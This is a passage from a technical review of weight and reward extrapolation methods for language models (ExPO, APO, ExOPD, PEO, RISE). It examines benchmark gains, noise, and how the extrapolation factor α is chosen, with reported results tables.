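| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 26.92% | 32.54% | 2,529 |
| APO, round 2 | 29.56% | 37.53% | 2,636 |
| The same model, extrapolated | 29.73% | 38.65% | 2,799 |
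| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 29.95% | 37.64% | 2,736 |
| APO, round 3 | 31.73% | 39.38% | 2,950 |

APO finished 1.78 points ahead of iterative DPO after three rounds, with answers about 8% longer. That margin is weak evidence on its own, because the benchmark's standard error for a single model is roughly 1.6 points at this level. The claim of faster progress fits better with APO's second-round result, which almost matched iterative DPO's third with shorter answers. On MT-Bench, APO scored 7.53 after three rounds and iterative DPO 7.43, both below the starting model's 7.64. On the five categories other than mathematics, coding and reasoning, APO scored 9.57, compared with 9.14 for both iterative DPO and the starting model.

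He, Yuan and Gu describe ExPO as the special case of APO with a single round, and contrast the proof behind momentum with ExPO's unproved blend assumption. The special case is not exact, because APO never outputs an extrapolated model. One round of it would output the ordinary DPO model, whereas ExPO outputs the extrapolated one. The proof doesn't cover ExPO either. In Nesterov's scheme, the next step starts from the extrapolated point and can correct an overshoot, but ExPO takes no next step. The bound also requires α below 1, and the best-known ExPO result used 2.5. The table does contain a test of ExPO, because the extrapolated round-1 model is an ExPO model. It gained 2.88 points, while the same step after round 2 gained only 0.17.

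### Reward extrapolation in distillation

A third way to reach the extrapolated distribution is to train a model towards it. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models (2025)* trains a model towards the mixture from decoding-time realignment, so only one model has to run afterwards. In 2026 the idea spread through research into on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities at each position.

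Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that this kind of distillation is already KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Let π* be the teacher and π_ref any reference model. Minimising the divergence of the student π from the teacher is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

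because the two π_ref terms cancel. The logarithm acts as the reward, and the penalty has β = 1. Multiplying the reward by λ = 1 + α has the same effect as weakening the penalty to 1/(1 + α), and the optimum becomes log π = log π* + α(log π* − log π_ref), up to a constant. The team call this reward extrapolation, and the method ExOPD.

The tests of ExOPD used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning produced one teacher for mathematics and one for code, and the student started from the model as it was before that training. With α = 0.25, the ExOPD student averaged 48.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The teacher scored 46.0%, ordinary distillation 46.5%, and ExPO, with the better of α = 0.25 and 0.5, 45.8%. On code, the ExOPD student scored 62.1%, the teacher 61.2%, ordinary distillation 60.8% and ExPO 61.0%. At α = 0.5, ExOPD could become unstable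 and lose accuracy. When the aim was to merge both teachers into one model, ExPO scored higher than ExOPD on code (62.6% against 62.0%) but lower on mathematics (45.0% against 47.7%).

These teachers bear on the weaker-penalty reading because Yang and colleagues trained them with a KL coefficient of zero. Going past the teachers still helped, even though no explicit penalty had held them back. Unfinished training could also explain the gain, and the team tried to rule this out by giving the mathematics teacher 100 more steps of reinforcement learning, which brought it only to 46.9%. However, when they repeated the experiment with teachers trained for 1,200 steps, ExOPD's lead over the mathematics teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, while its lead on code grew slightly, from 0.9 to 1.2. For mathematics, at least, much of the gain seems to depend on a teacher that still had room to improve.

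Later results are mixed. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, found in a similar comparison that α = 0.25 raised mathematics accuracy from 46.28% to 47.47% over ordinary distillation but lowered code accuracy from 62.55% to 61.72%. The best α for code was 0.5. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, tried four pairs of models, and in all four the student trained by reward extrapolation performed worse than its teacher. They attribute this to noise, because the usual implementation estimates the extra term from a single sampled token, and that term's contribution to the variance grows with α². Their method avoids this noise by extrapolating the network's internal activations, which involve no sampling.

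The formula has a more basic weakness, which also affects decoding-time realignment. It can greatly amplify a change that is too small to notice in the teacher's behaviour and is quite possibly an accident of training. Suppose the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.001% and the teacher gives it 0.1%. The teacher still almost never uses the token, but its probability has risen by a factor of 100. Extrapolation raises it further, to about 0.3% at α = 0.25, about 9% at α = 1 and about 99% at α = 2.5.

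*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) analyses the problem with a fixed α, which moves the target a short way at some positions in the text and a long way at others, and can put substantial probability on tokens the teacher rarely predicts. The method therefore caps the KL divergence between target and teacher at every position, which also limits the probability such tokens can receive. Sun and colleagues instead reduce the extrapolation at tokens where student and teacher disagree. This raised their scores to 47.66% on mathematics and 63.45% on code, about what the best fixed α for each task achieved. ExPO has no comparable control because it uses the same α for every weight, and hence for every token.

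*RISE* comes closest to combining the distillation and momentum ideas. After each reinforcement learning update, Li, Yavuz and Joty extrapolate past the new checkpoint, in either the weights or the logits, and use the result only as a teacher for the next stretch of training. In the logit version, the student's loss is, up to a constant and before a change they make for numerical stability,

$$(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

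where π0 and π1 are now the checkpoints before and after the update. The first term holds the student near the new checkpoint and the second pushes it away from the old one. The next update then starts from the student and earns its reward from checked answers, so it can undo an extrapolation that went wrong. The method beat reinforcement learning alone in mathematics, science, coding and multi-step agent tasks, and took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long to run.

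## Measured gains on partly trained and fully trained models

Most of the evidence that ExPO improves models comes from experiments by Zheng and colleagues. They extrapolated Zephyr models that had received only part of the usual preference training, twelve fully trained models from other publishers, and models trained with seven other preference algorithms. The results cover only models from 2023 and 2024, which are weak by current standards.

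### Zephyr 7B with part of its preference training

The full training run, which produces zephyr-7b-dpo, takes 478 steps of DPO. Zheng's team started again from the same SFT checkpoint with the same settings, but used only a fraction of the preference pairs and therefore of the steps. Their recipe lowers the learning rate gradually over a run, so each partial run was presumably a complete short training and not a snapshot from the middle of the long one. They then extrapolated each model, using the reward model to choose α, which ranged from 25 for the shortest run to 0.3 for the full one. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the results were:

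| Share of training | Steps (approx.) | Length-controlled win rate, as trained | Extrapolated | Raw win rate, as trained | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 0 | 8.7% | – | 4.7% | – |
| 5% | 24 | 9.1% | 14.7% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 48 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 96 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.6% | 22.7% |
| 40% | 191 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| 100% | 478 | 17.3% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

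Extrapolation helped in every row. After 24 steps, DPO had hardly changed the model's score, but the weights had already moved in a useful direction. Extrapolating that change raised the score to 14.7%, about the same as 191 steps of ordinary training.

The extrapolated models from 10%, 20% and 40% of the training steps all had higher raw win rates than the fully trained model's 14.7%. Only the 20% model also beat the fully trained model on length-controlled win rate, while the 10% and 40% models finished about a point behind it. These three extrapolated models are the only ones in the table whose raw win rate is higher than their length-controlled win rate, which suggests that they wrote longer answers than the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo.

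Zheng's team emphasise the 20% row most, where the extrapolated model leads the fully trained one by four points. If the two scores were independent and every comparison a plain win or loss, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.0 points. Both models answered the same 805 instructions, which should reduce the error somewhat. But each row comes from a single training run, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs. The scores after extrapolation also rise, fall and rise again as training lengthens. Zheng's team attribute the drop at 40% to a bias toward long answers that the model picks up later in training, but some of the drop could be chance.

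Extrapolation also improved the fully trained model, from 17.3% to 20.2%. That score is 1.1 points below the extrapolated 20% model, a difference well within the noise. Someone who already has the fully trained model would therefore gain little by going back to an earlier stage. The main advantage of the short run is that it takes less compute.

Zheng and colleagues report that this takes about 3 GPU hours, against about 12 for full training. Nearly all the saving comes from the skipped training steps, since a fifth of the full training would take 2.4 GPU hours. The saving is small in absolute terms because DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model takes little compute. The short run also needs as much memory as the long one, and the team trained on four A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. Extrapolating a model that someone else has trained requires less hardware, because trying out values of α only involves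 generating text, for which one 24 GB GPU is enough at this size.

### The control with extra training data

The comparison might be unfair to ordinary training, because ExPO uses a development set of about 1,000 prompts to choose α and the baselines make no use of it. Zheng's team therefore trained each baseline further on the development data, including its preference labels, which ExPO never uses. They then compared the average reward on the development prompts:

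| Share of training | As trained | After further training on the development data | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 | 3.33 | 4.79 |
| 10% | 3.59 | 3.73 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 4.46 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 5.33 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 5.64 | 5.81 |

The extra training made almost no difference, even though the team scored the models on prompts they had just trained on. This is about what one would expect, since a thousand pairs fill only eight batches. Between the 10% and 20% runs, the reward rose by 0.78 for some 6,000 additional pairs, or about 0.13 per thousand. The development data added 0.14 to the 10% model. The development pairs therefore raised the reward no more than other pairs would, so ExPO's advantage doesn't come from 1,000 extra examples.

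The control does not give the baselines the other resource that ExPO uses, the reward model. This model was trained on preference comparisons, so its scores carry information that isn't in the Zephyr training data. A closer comparison would use the reward model to label new answers for the baselines to train on. Still, ExPO takes very little from the reward model. It uses the scores only to choose among four to six values of α, which can find a better model only if one exists along the line.

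The reward scores also predict the benchmark results only loosely. After extrapolation, the 40% and 100% models have nearly the same reward (5.80 and 5.81), but their length-controlled win rates are 16.6% and 20.2%. By reward alone, the extrapolated models from 10%, 20% and 40% of the training steps would all rank above the fully trained model without extrapolation.

### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether extrapolation improves models that their publishers considered finished, a more practical question for users of open models. They picked twelve widely downloaded models, from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, with disclosed training details and a public SFT checkpoint. The Zephyr and Tulu 2 models were trained with DPO, the Starling and InternLM2 models with RLHF, and Snorkel and llama3-8b-iter with iterative DPO. The team chose α between 0.1 and 0.5 for each model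 and then ran the benchmarks.

| Model | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 6.7 → 10.6 (+3.8) | 10.0 → 13.6 (+3.6) | 6.85 → 6.87 (+0.02) |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 10.2 → 11.1 (+0.9) | 13.2 → 14.0 (+0.8) | 7.02 → 7.06 (+0.04) |
| starling-7b-alpha | 15.0 → 18.2 (+3.2) | 18.3 → 19.5 (+1.2) | 7.82 → 7.91 (+0.09) |
| starling-7b-beta | 26.6 → 29.6 (+3.0) | 25.8 → 26.4 (+0.7) | 8.10 → 8.18 (+0.08) |
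| snorkel-7b | 24.7 → 28.8 (+4.1) | 24.0 → 26.4 (+2.4) | 7.63 → 7.69 (+0.07) |
| llama3-8b-iter | 29.2 → 32.7 (+3.5) | 36.0 → 37.8 (+1.8) | 8.08 → 8.45 (+0.37) |
| internlm2-1.8b | 3.8 → 5.2 (+1.5) | 4.0 → 4.3 (+0.3) | 5.17 → 5.26 (+0.08) |
| internlm2-7b | 20.5 → 28.1 (+7.6) | 18.3 → 22.7 (+4.4) | 7.72 → 7.80 (+0.08) |
| internlm2-20b | 36.1 → 46.2 (+10.1) | 24.9 → 27.2 (+2.4) | 8.13 → 8.26 (+0.13) |
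| tulu-2-dpo-7b | 8.5 → 11.5 (+3.0) | 10.2 → 11.7 (+1.5) | 6.35 → 6.38 (+0.03) |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 11.2 → 15.6 (+4.3) | 15.5 → 17.6 (+2.1) | 7.00 → 7.26 (+0.26) |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 15.4 → 23.0 (+7.6) | 21.2 → 25.7 (+4.5) | 7.79 → 8.03 (+0.24) |
| **Average** | 17.3 → 21.7 (+4.4) | 18.5 → 20.6 (+2.1) | 7.31 → 7.43 (+0.12) |

Because of rounding, some gains differ in the last digit from the difference between the two scores shown.

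All 36 changes are positive. If extrapolation did nothing and each length-controlled score were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all twelve rising would be 1 in 4,096. The models are not fully independent, since several share a family and a recipe, but the pattern is still hard to explain as luck.

Controlling for response length roughly halves the average gain. The raw win rate rises by 4.4 points, a quarter of its starting value, while the length-controlled win rate rises by 2.1 points, about a ninth. The raw gain is larger for every model. The difference is greatest for InternLM2 20B, whose gain falls from 10.1 points to 2.4, and almost zero for zephyr-7b-alpha. Even the 2.1-point average may be a slight overestimate, because the length correction is incomplete.

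Raw AlpacaEval win rates can be misleading. In the scores that the team copied from the leaderboard, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a raw win rate of 22.1%, less than half the 46.2% of the extrapolated InternLM2 20B. After correction for length, GPT-4 leads by 35.3% to 27.2%. Even the corrected figures are questionable, because they rank llama3-8b-iter, which has 8 billion parameters, above that version of GPT-4 both before and after extrapolation. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 is still ahead, with 8.96 against 8.45.

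Much of the variation in gains between models could be noise. The gains across all twelve models have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, no larger than the error expected in a single measured gain. Zheng's team stress that the method scales with model size, and in the Tulu 2 family the length-controlled gain does rise with size, from 1.5 points at 7B to 2.1 at 13B and 4.5 at 70B. But in the InternLM2 family, the middle model gained the most. The average gain is more reliable than any single model's gain, with a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, assuming the twelve models are independent.

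If extrapolation helps because the KL penalty was too strong, a model trained under a strong penalty should gain more than one trained under a weak penalty. Zephyr-7b-beta, trained with β = 0.1, gained 0.8 points, while zephyr-7b-dpo from the partial-training experiment, trained with β = 0.01, gained 2.8 before rounding. This is the opposite of the prediction, but the two models differ in more than β, and the difference between their gains is not much larger than the noise.

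### The corrected MT-Bench score

In the 2024 text, Zheng and colleagues reported that extrapolation raised InternLM2 7B's MT-Bench score from 7.14 to 7.80. They quoted this gain of 0.66 in the abstract's companion figures and in the introduction as the method's largest on that benchmark. The later text gives the same score for the extrapolated model but 7.72 for the original, which reduces the gain to 0.08. The team had made this change by December 2024, when it appeared in the Hugging Face model card for *Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO-ExPO*, another of their extrapolated models.

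The correction lowers the average MT-Bench gain over the twelve models from 0.17 to 0.12, and the largest gain is now 0.37, for llama3-8b-iter. InternLM2 7B's AlpacaEval scores are the same in the 2024 text and on the card, so its length-controlled gain of 4.4 points, the second largest of the twelve, does not change.

The correction matters more for its size than for its effect on the average, because it changed the score of one unchanged model by 0.58, more than extrapolation changed the score of any of the twelve. A different prompt format, a repeated run or an error could have caused this. An MT-Bench score is the average of 160 marks, so a gain of 0.08 is about 13 extra points across all the answers. Nine of the twelve gains are 0.13 or less. Llama3-8b-iter and the two larger Tulu models account for more than half of the total gain.

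The models' gains also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Zephyr-7b-alpha has the third-largest length-controlled gain but the smallest MT-Bench gain. Llama3-8b-iter has a below-average length-controlled gain but by far the largest MT-Bench gain. The MT-Bench results therefore support the direction of the effect but add little evidence about its size.

### Seven other preference algorithms

DPO and RLHF both keep the model near its starting point, explicitly or implicitly, so it was unclear whether extrapolation would work with methods designed differently. In the later version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated models trained with seven other algorithms. Some of these models improved, but among the Mistral-based ones, the gains were close to zero for RRHF and SimPO and zero for KTO.

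RRHF ranks several answers to a prompt and trains the model to assign higher probability per token to the better ones. SimPO compares pairs of answers by average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer higher by a set margin. Neither method uses a reference model, so neither has a KL penalty for extrapolation to weaken. That would fit the weaker-penalty explanation, but KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, doesn't fit it because it uses a reference model. A simpler possibility is that these training runs ended near the peak of the score along the line, as on the "finished" curve in the earlier example, in which case no positive α would help.

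SimPO also gained little from extrapolation when training started from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the version hosted on Hugging Face, extrapolating with α = 0.3 raised the raw win rate from 40.5% to 40.6% and the length-controlled win rate from 44.7% to 45.8%. The benchmark's standard error for a single model is about 1.8 points at this level, so neither change is clear evidence of an improvement. The length-controlled gain is larger than the raw gain, unlike in any of the twelve models above. SimPO's loss divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, which reduces the training pressure toward longer answers and leaves less of that tendency for extrapolation to amplify.

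This model also has an unusual starting point, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's own preference training. The weight difference therefore contains only the last of several rounds, and extrapolating it leaves the effects of Meta's training unchanged.

These results weaken the claim that most open models are under-trained. The twelve released models all improved, but they were a selection of popular models trained mainly with DPO and RLHF. Across a wider range of algorithms, some models did not measurably improve when extrapolated further in the direction of their training.

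### Tests by other teams

No independent team appears to have repeated either the partial-training experiment or the twelve-model comparison on newer models. The Allen Institute for AI releases the checkpoints needed to do so for its open models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to regional varieties of a language, lists public SFT and DPO checkpoints for OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B, for OLMo 3 at 7B, for OLMo 3.1 at 32B and for Tülu 3 at 8B. For most of these, the institute also released a later model trained further with reinforcement learning, so a test could show whether extrapolating the DPO model brings it closer to the model that was actually trained further. Testing the smaller pairs would require only a single GPU and a reward model.

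Published tests by others cover parts of the question. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, examined whether the training loss of zephyr-7b-dpo, the fully trained model from the experiment above, was still falling when training stopped. They computed the gradient of the DPO loss on UltraFeedback at several points between the aligned checkpoint and the extrapolated model, and added up the slopes along the way to estimate how the loss changed. The estimated loss fell for small α, then rose as α grew until it was higher than at the aligned checkpoint.

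This directly tests the condition in the 2024 first-order argument, that the slope at the aligned checkpoint still points towards improvement, and the condition held. But the test measured DPO loss, which is easier to improve than a benchmark score. The loss on each pair the model already ranks correctly keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows, and extrapolation widens margins. A modest step past the aligned checkpoint would therefore lower the loss for most models that rank most of their pairs correctly, whether or not people would prefer the new answers.

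Tang and colleagues then tried α from −1 to 1 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Interpolation did better than extrapolation on most of them. The exception was IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. Extrapolation helped significantly on that test. With Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B, the better direction sometimes differed between models on the same test. They conclude that extrapolation isn't the key to ExPO's success and that the direction should be chosen based on the data. However, their experiment isn't a fair test of ExPO. They didn't have Meta's SFT checkpoint, so they had to measure the weight difference from the pretrained model, and that difference includes the effect of SFT. Most of the eight tests also measure abilities that preference training doesn't aim to improve.

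Two outside experiments extrapolated after successive rounds of DPO, and in both the gain was smaller after the second round, which agrees with the partial-training result that the gain shrinks as training continues. *Video-Text Dataset Construction from Multi-AI Feedback (2024)* applied the method to a model that answers questions about videos, with α from 0.1 to 0.5. After the first round, every extrapolated model beat the one it came from, and 0.5 was best. After the second, the improvement was smaller and depended on choosing α well. In the momentum experiments of He, Yuan and Gu, extrapolation helped much less after the second round than after the first. Their first-round gain in length-controlled win rate is close to the average for the twelve models, and it is the closest result to an independent replication on the same benchmark.

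Much larger gains appear in a method that combines two weight differences. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, (not the Liu of decoding-time realignment) trained two DPO models from each SFT checkpoint, one to be helpful and one to be harmless. The method blends the two models and then adds a further multiple of each one's weight difference. The released reward model for helpfulness gave these average scores on the AlpacaEval instructions:

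| Pretrained model | SFT checkpoint | DPO for helpfulness | Blend of both DPO models | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.30 | 3.93 | 3.01 | 13.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 3.70 | 2.83 | 12.06 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.77 | 11.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.66 | 6.71 | 7.39 | 8.72 |

Harmlessness scores also improved on these instructions. For Llama 1, extrapolation added about 10 points, while DPO had added fewer than 4. For Gemma and Mistral, neither DPO model scored higher than the SFT checkpoint. The first-order formula, which multiplies the gain from training by α, therefore predicts no improvement from extrapolation, but the scores rose. Either the score curves sharply upwards beyond the trained models, or the reward model was responding to some feature of the text other than helpfulness.

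Liu measured the results with reward and cost models that came with the same dataset as the training pairs, so the second possibility is hard to rule out. Zheng's team chose α with a reward model but tested the result with a different judge, and found much smaller gains. Liu's experiment shows that extrapolation can raise a reward score on models outside the original twelve, but it is much weaker evidence that people would like the answers better.

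*Extrapolation Merging* (2025) compares ExPO with other ways of improving models that have had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. It tests four models, two based on Llama 3 8B and two on the larger Mistral NeMo. ExPO changed their average scores on five benchmarks by +1.4, +0.5, +0.2 and −0.1 points. The 1.4-point gain came entirely from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the model solved 12 more, while its other four scores barely changed. These results are roughly what one would expect if the benefit of extrapolation depends on earlier training towards a preference signal, which imitating example answers does not provide.

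In 2026, an outside team, Yang and colleagues, reported distillation experiments in which ExPO barely changed the performance of models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. For models trained on preferences, the measured gains still come from one team's experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, and from a few partial checks by others.

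## Choosing how far to extrapolate

All of these gains depend on α, and the best value varies widely between models. Zheng and colleagues used α = 25 for the Zephyr model given 5% of its preference training and α = 0.1 for the released zephyr-7b-beta. They searched for these values because the first-order argument gives no way to calculate them in advance.

### The search procedure

Zheng and colleagues choose the α that produces the model whose answers to about 1,000 development prompts get the highest average score from a reward model. They test every candidate with the same random seed and sampling settings, which include small penalties on repeated words. These penalties could hide mild repetition in a model extrapolated slightly too far, and a user who runs that model without them might then see the repetition.

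For the Zephyr model with 20% of its training, α values of 1, 2, 2.5 and 3 were tried, and 2.5 was kept. Both 2 and 3 gave a lower reward, so the reward probably peaks between them.

The searches for the partly and fully trained Zephyr models gave these results:

| Share of training | Values of α tried | Chosen α | Total multiple (1 + α) | Multiple × share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5, 10, 20, 25, 30 | 25 | 26 | 1.3 |
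| 10% | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1, 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

### Why less training allows a larger α

α is a multiple of the weight difference, and a short training run produces a small weight difference. An α of 8 applied to a tenth of the training may therefore move the weights no further than an α below 1 applied to all of it. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the total distance from the SFT checkpoint, in units of the full training run, assuming that the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. The chosen values of α differ by a factor of more than 80, but the estimated distances only by a factor of about two. On this estimate, the best extrapolated models all lie at a broadly similar distance from the SFT checkpoint, and a run that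 stops earlier needs a larger α to get there.

Distance is only approximately proportional to the number of training steps. Each step uses a different batch of examples, so part of its movement is noise that later steps partly cancel. A short run has fewer steps in which to cancel this noise, so it has probably moved further than its share of the steps suggests. If so, the true distances for the 5% and 10% models are larger than the table shows.

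The same noise explains why a large α can't fully make up for missing training. If the useful part of the movement grows in proportion to the number of steps and the noise grows with their square root, the ratio of noise to useful movement is about 4.5 times as large in the 5% model as in the full run. Extrapolation multiplies both by 26, so it doesn't reduce that ratio. This fits the results, where the 5% model had the lowest reward of the five even at its best α. Zheng's team also conclude that so little data does not give an accurate direction. The 40% model's bias toward long answers may be why its best α was so small.

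### Past the peak

As α increases, the average reward rises to a peak and then falls sharply. Answers also get longer, usually reaching 500 to 600 tokens at the peak, and they keep lengthening beyond it. If α is far too large, the model collapses and some of its answers never end.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token. Suppose the SFT checkpoint produces it with probability 10% after each sentence, for an average of 10 sentences per answer, and preference training lowers this probability to 8%, for an average of 12.5. A reader might not notice the difference. Extrapolating the log-probabilities then gives about 14 sentences at α = 0.5, 22 at α = 2.5 and 134 at α = 10. ExPO extrapolates weights, so the real numbers will differ, but the growth is exponential at first and can quickly make answers far too long. Other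 small changes can grow in the same way.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* attributes a similar rise and fall in its experiments to errors in the estimated direction, which grow with step length.

The search avoids a total collapse, since a good reward model gives gibberish a low score. It is less reliable at detecting rare failures. If 10 of the 1,000 answers never end and each scores five points lower than it otherwise would, the average falls by only 0.05. Extrapolation raised the fully trained Zephyr model's reward by 0.15, so the search could easily choose a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred. Checking the longest answers as well as the average would catch this with almost no extra work.

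α doesn't have to be exact. If the reward follows a quadratic curve, either half or 1.5 times the best α still gives three quarters of the possible gain. The measured curves fall sharply after the peak, though, so a slightly small α is safer than a slightly large one.

### Released models at the edge of the range

For the twelve released models, Zheng's team searched a narrower range, from 0.1 to 0.5:

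| Chosen α | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | zephyr-7b-beta |
| 0.2 | starling-7b-alpha |
| 0.3 | zephyr-7b-alpha, snorkel-7b, llama3-8b-iter |
| 0.5 | starling-7b-beta, all three InternLM2 models, all three Tulu 2 models |

All twelve searches include 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The other values vary by model and lie next to the one finally chosen, so the team probably started with the three shared values and then tried others near the best of them.

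Seven of the twelve models ended at α = 0.5, the largest value tried. Their reward was still higher at 0.5 than at 0.4, so a larger α might have scored better. The test on video models described earlier has the same limitation, because 0.5 was both the best value after the first round and the largest tried. In the partial-training experiment, the team tested values on both sides of every chosen α.

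The benchmark gains for the released models may therefore be lower than the method could achieve. It is hard to say by how much, because the peak could be just above 0.5, where the curve is nearly flat, or well beyond it. A higher reward also might not raise the length-controlled win rate, especially if the answers got longer. The seven models at 0.5 gained an average of 2.3 points on that measure and the other five gained 2.0, so within this range the gain was not closely related to the chosen α.

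The α selected for Zephyr-7b-beta was at the lower end of the search range, so its best α could be anywhere from just above zero to somewhat over 0.1. Its gain of 0.8 points was among the smallest.

None of these searches includes a negative α, which would interpolate back towards the SFT checkpoint, but negative values are worth including. *OPDArena* (2026), a study of learning and forgetting in distillation, scales weight changes by total multiples from 0 to 2, or α from −1 to 1 in this report's notation. The best values of α were negative for changes made by supervised fine-tuning and positive for changes made by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The best α also depends on what one measures, as Tang and colleagues' mixed results on eight tests showed. An α chosen for its reward on chat prompts may be wrong for a model meant mainly for coding.

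### How noise affects the choice

Zheng's searches compare rewards, and the differences near the peak may be small. The momentum experiments in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* show how erratic such comparisons can be. The team measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for six values of α after the first round of DPO, and again after the second:

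| α | Round 1 | Round 2, from the previous trained model | Round 2, from the round's starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extrapolation) | 25.35% | 29.56% | 29.56% |
| 0.1 | 27.41% | 28.11% | 28.23% |
| 0.2 | 25.30% | 29.15% | 28.16% |
| 0.3 | 28.23% | 29.73% | 27.21% |
| 0.4 | 24.40% | 28.70% | 28.44% |
| 0.5 | 25.52% | 29.33% | 29.75% |
| 0.6 | 26.57% | 30.62% | 28.90% |
| Average of the six | 26.24% | 29.27% | 28.45% |

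In the first round, the win rate falls by 2.1 points between α = 0.1 and 0.2, then rises by 2.9 and falls by 3.8, so it does not follow a smooth curve with one peak. He, Yuan and Gu suggest that small values of α underuse the momentum and large ones overcompensate, but that would not explain why 0.1 does better than 0.2, or 0.6 better than 0.5.

Noise explains the pattern better. A single win rate at this level has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the six first-round scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, so they are consistent with α making no difference between 0.1 and 0.6. If so, the highest of six independent scores would still beat their average by about 2 points by chance, and the score at α = 0.3 beats it by 2.0.

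The 2.88-point gain reported earlier for the first-round model comes from the best of the six values, which was chosen on the same benchmark used to measure the gain. The average gain over all six values is only 0.9 points. *Extrapolation Merging* also chose its settings on test benchmarks. Zheng's team avoided this by choosing α on separate prompts.

After the second round, only α = 0.3 and 0.6 beat the model without extrapolation, and the average is slightly below it. He, Yuan and Gu kept 0.3 for both rounds, partly because their theory assumes a constant α. They also say the best α may increase as training goes on. The Zephyr results suggest the opposite, and 0.6 scored only 0.9 points higher than 0.3, which is too small a difference to settle the question.

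The last column is the closest to ExPO because it extrapolates from the checkpoint where that round's training began. Five of the six values lowered the score. The team attribute the less predictable results to a noisier direction, since this weight difference reflects only one round of training, while the difference from the previous trained model also includes earlier weight changes.

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, chose α in a sounder way, by searching for the settings on validation questions separate from the test questions. They fine-tuned four models on Chinese law, mathematics and logic problems, repeating the training ten times for each model and task. They then extrapolated from the checkpoint after one pass over the data through the checkpoint after two. Extrapolation alone improved the test score in 24 of 30 runs for each of three models and in all 30 for the fourth.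 The average gain per model was between 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points.

These are supervised models, so the result doesn't carry over directly to preference training. But even after a careful search, extrapolation failed to help in 18 of 120 runs, and it lowered one model's average score on mathematics by 0.17 points. A single training run, as in most of the ExPO experiments, can't show whether α suited the method or just that run.

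### Over-optimising the selecting reward model

A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want. If a search optimises the model's score hard enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. ExPO selects α by optimising a reward score, so it could have this problem.

Zheng's team reply that their reward model took no part in labelling the preference data or in training any of the models. It could still share biases with the source of the training labels. If both overrate long answers, for example, the search will choose too large an α.

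A better defence is that the search does very little optimisation. It picks one of about five models on a single line, and if their scores differed only by chance, the highest would beat the average by just 1.2 standard errors. Reinforcement learning adjusts billions of weights to raise the score. The search can still pick a poor model on that line, and the length-controlled win rate is a useful check because it comes from a different judge and corrects for length, the most obvious shared bias.

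### A separate α for each layer or token

ExPO uses the same α for every weight, although some parts of the network may benefit from a longer step than others. For future work, Zheng and colleagues propose finding a separate α for each module, such as a layer or one of its weight matrices, and replacing the external reward model with some signal from the models themselves.

With five candidate values for each of 32 layers, there are about 2 × 10²² combinations, too many to try. A practical method has to learn the values, which brings back some of the training that extrapolation was meant to avoid. Searching over so many values also makes over-optimisation more likely, because there are many more ways to raise the score.

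Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, combine both proposals in a method called SCALE, though for supervised fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on example answers with LoRA, which stores the weight change separately from the original weights, then freeze both.
2. Give each module a small "gate" that reads the module's input at each token and returns a multiplier for the weight change. The multiplier starts at 1, which corresponds to α = 0. A multiplier above 1 extrapolates the change, one between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative one reverses it.
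3. Train only the gates, to make the model's next-token predictions more confident. The measure is entropy, which is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability.

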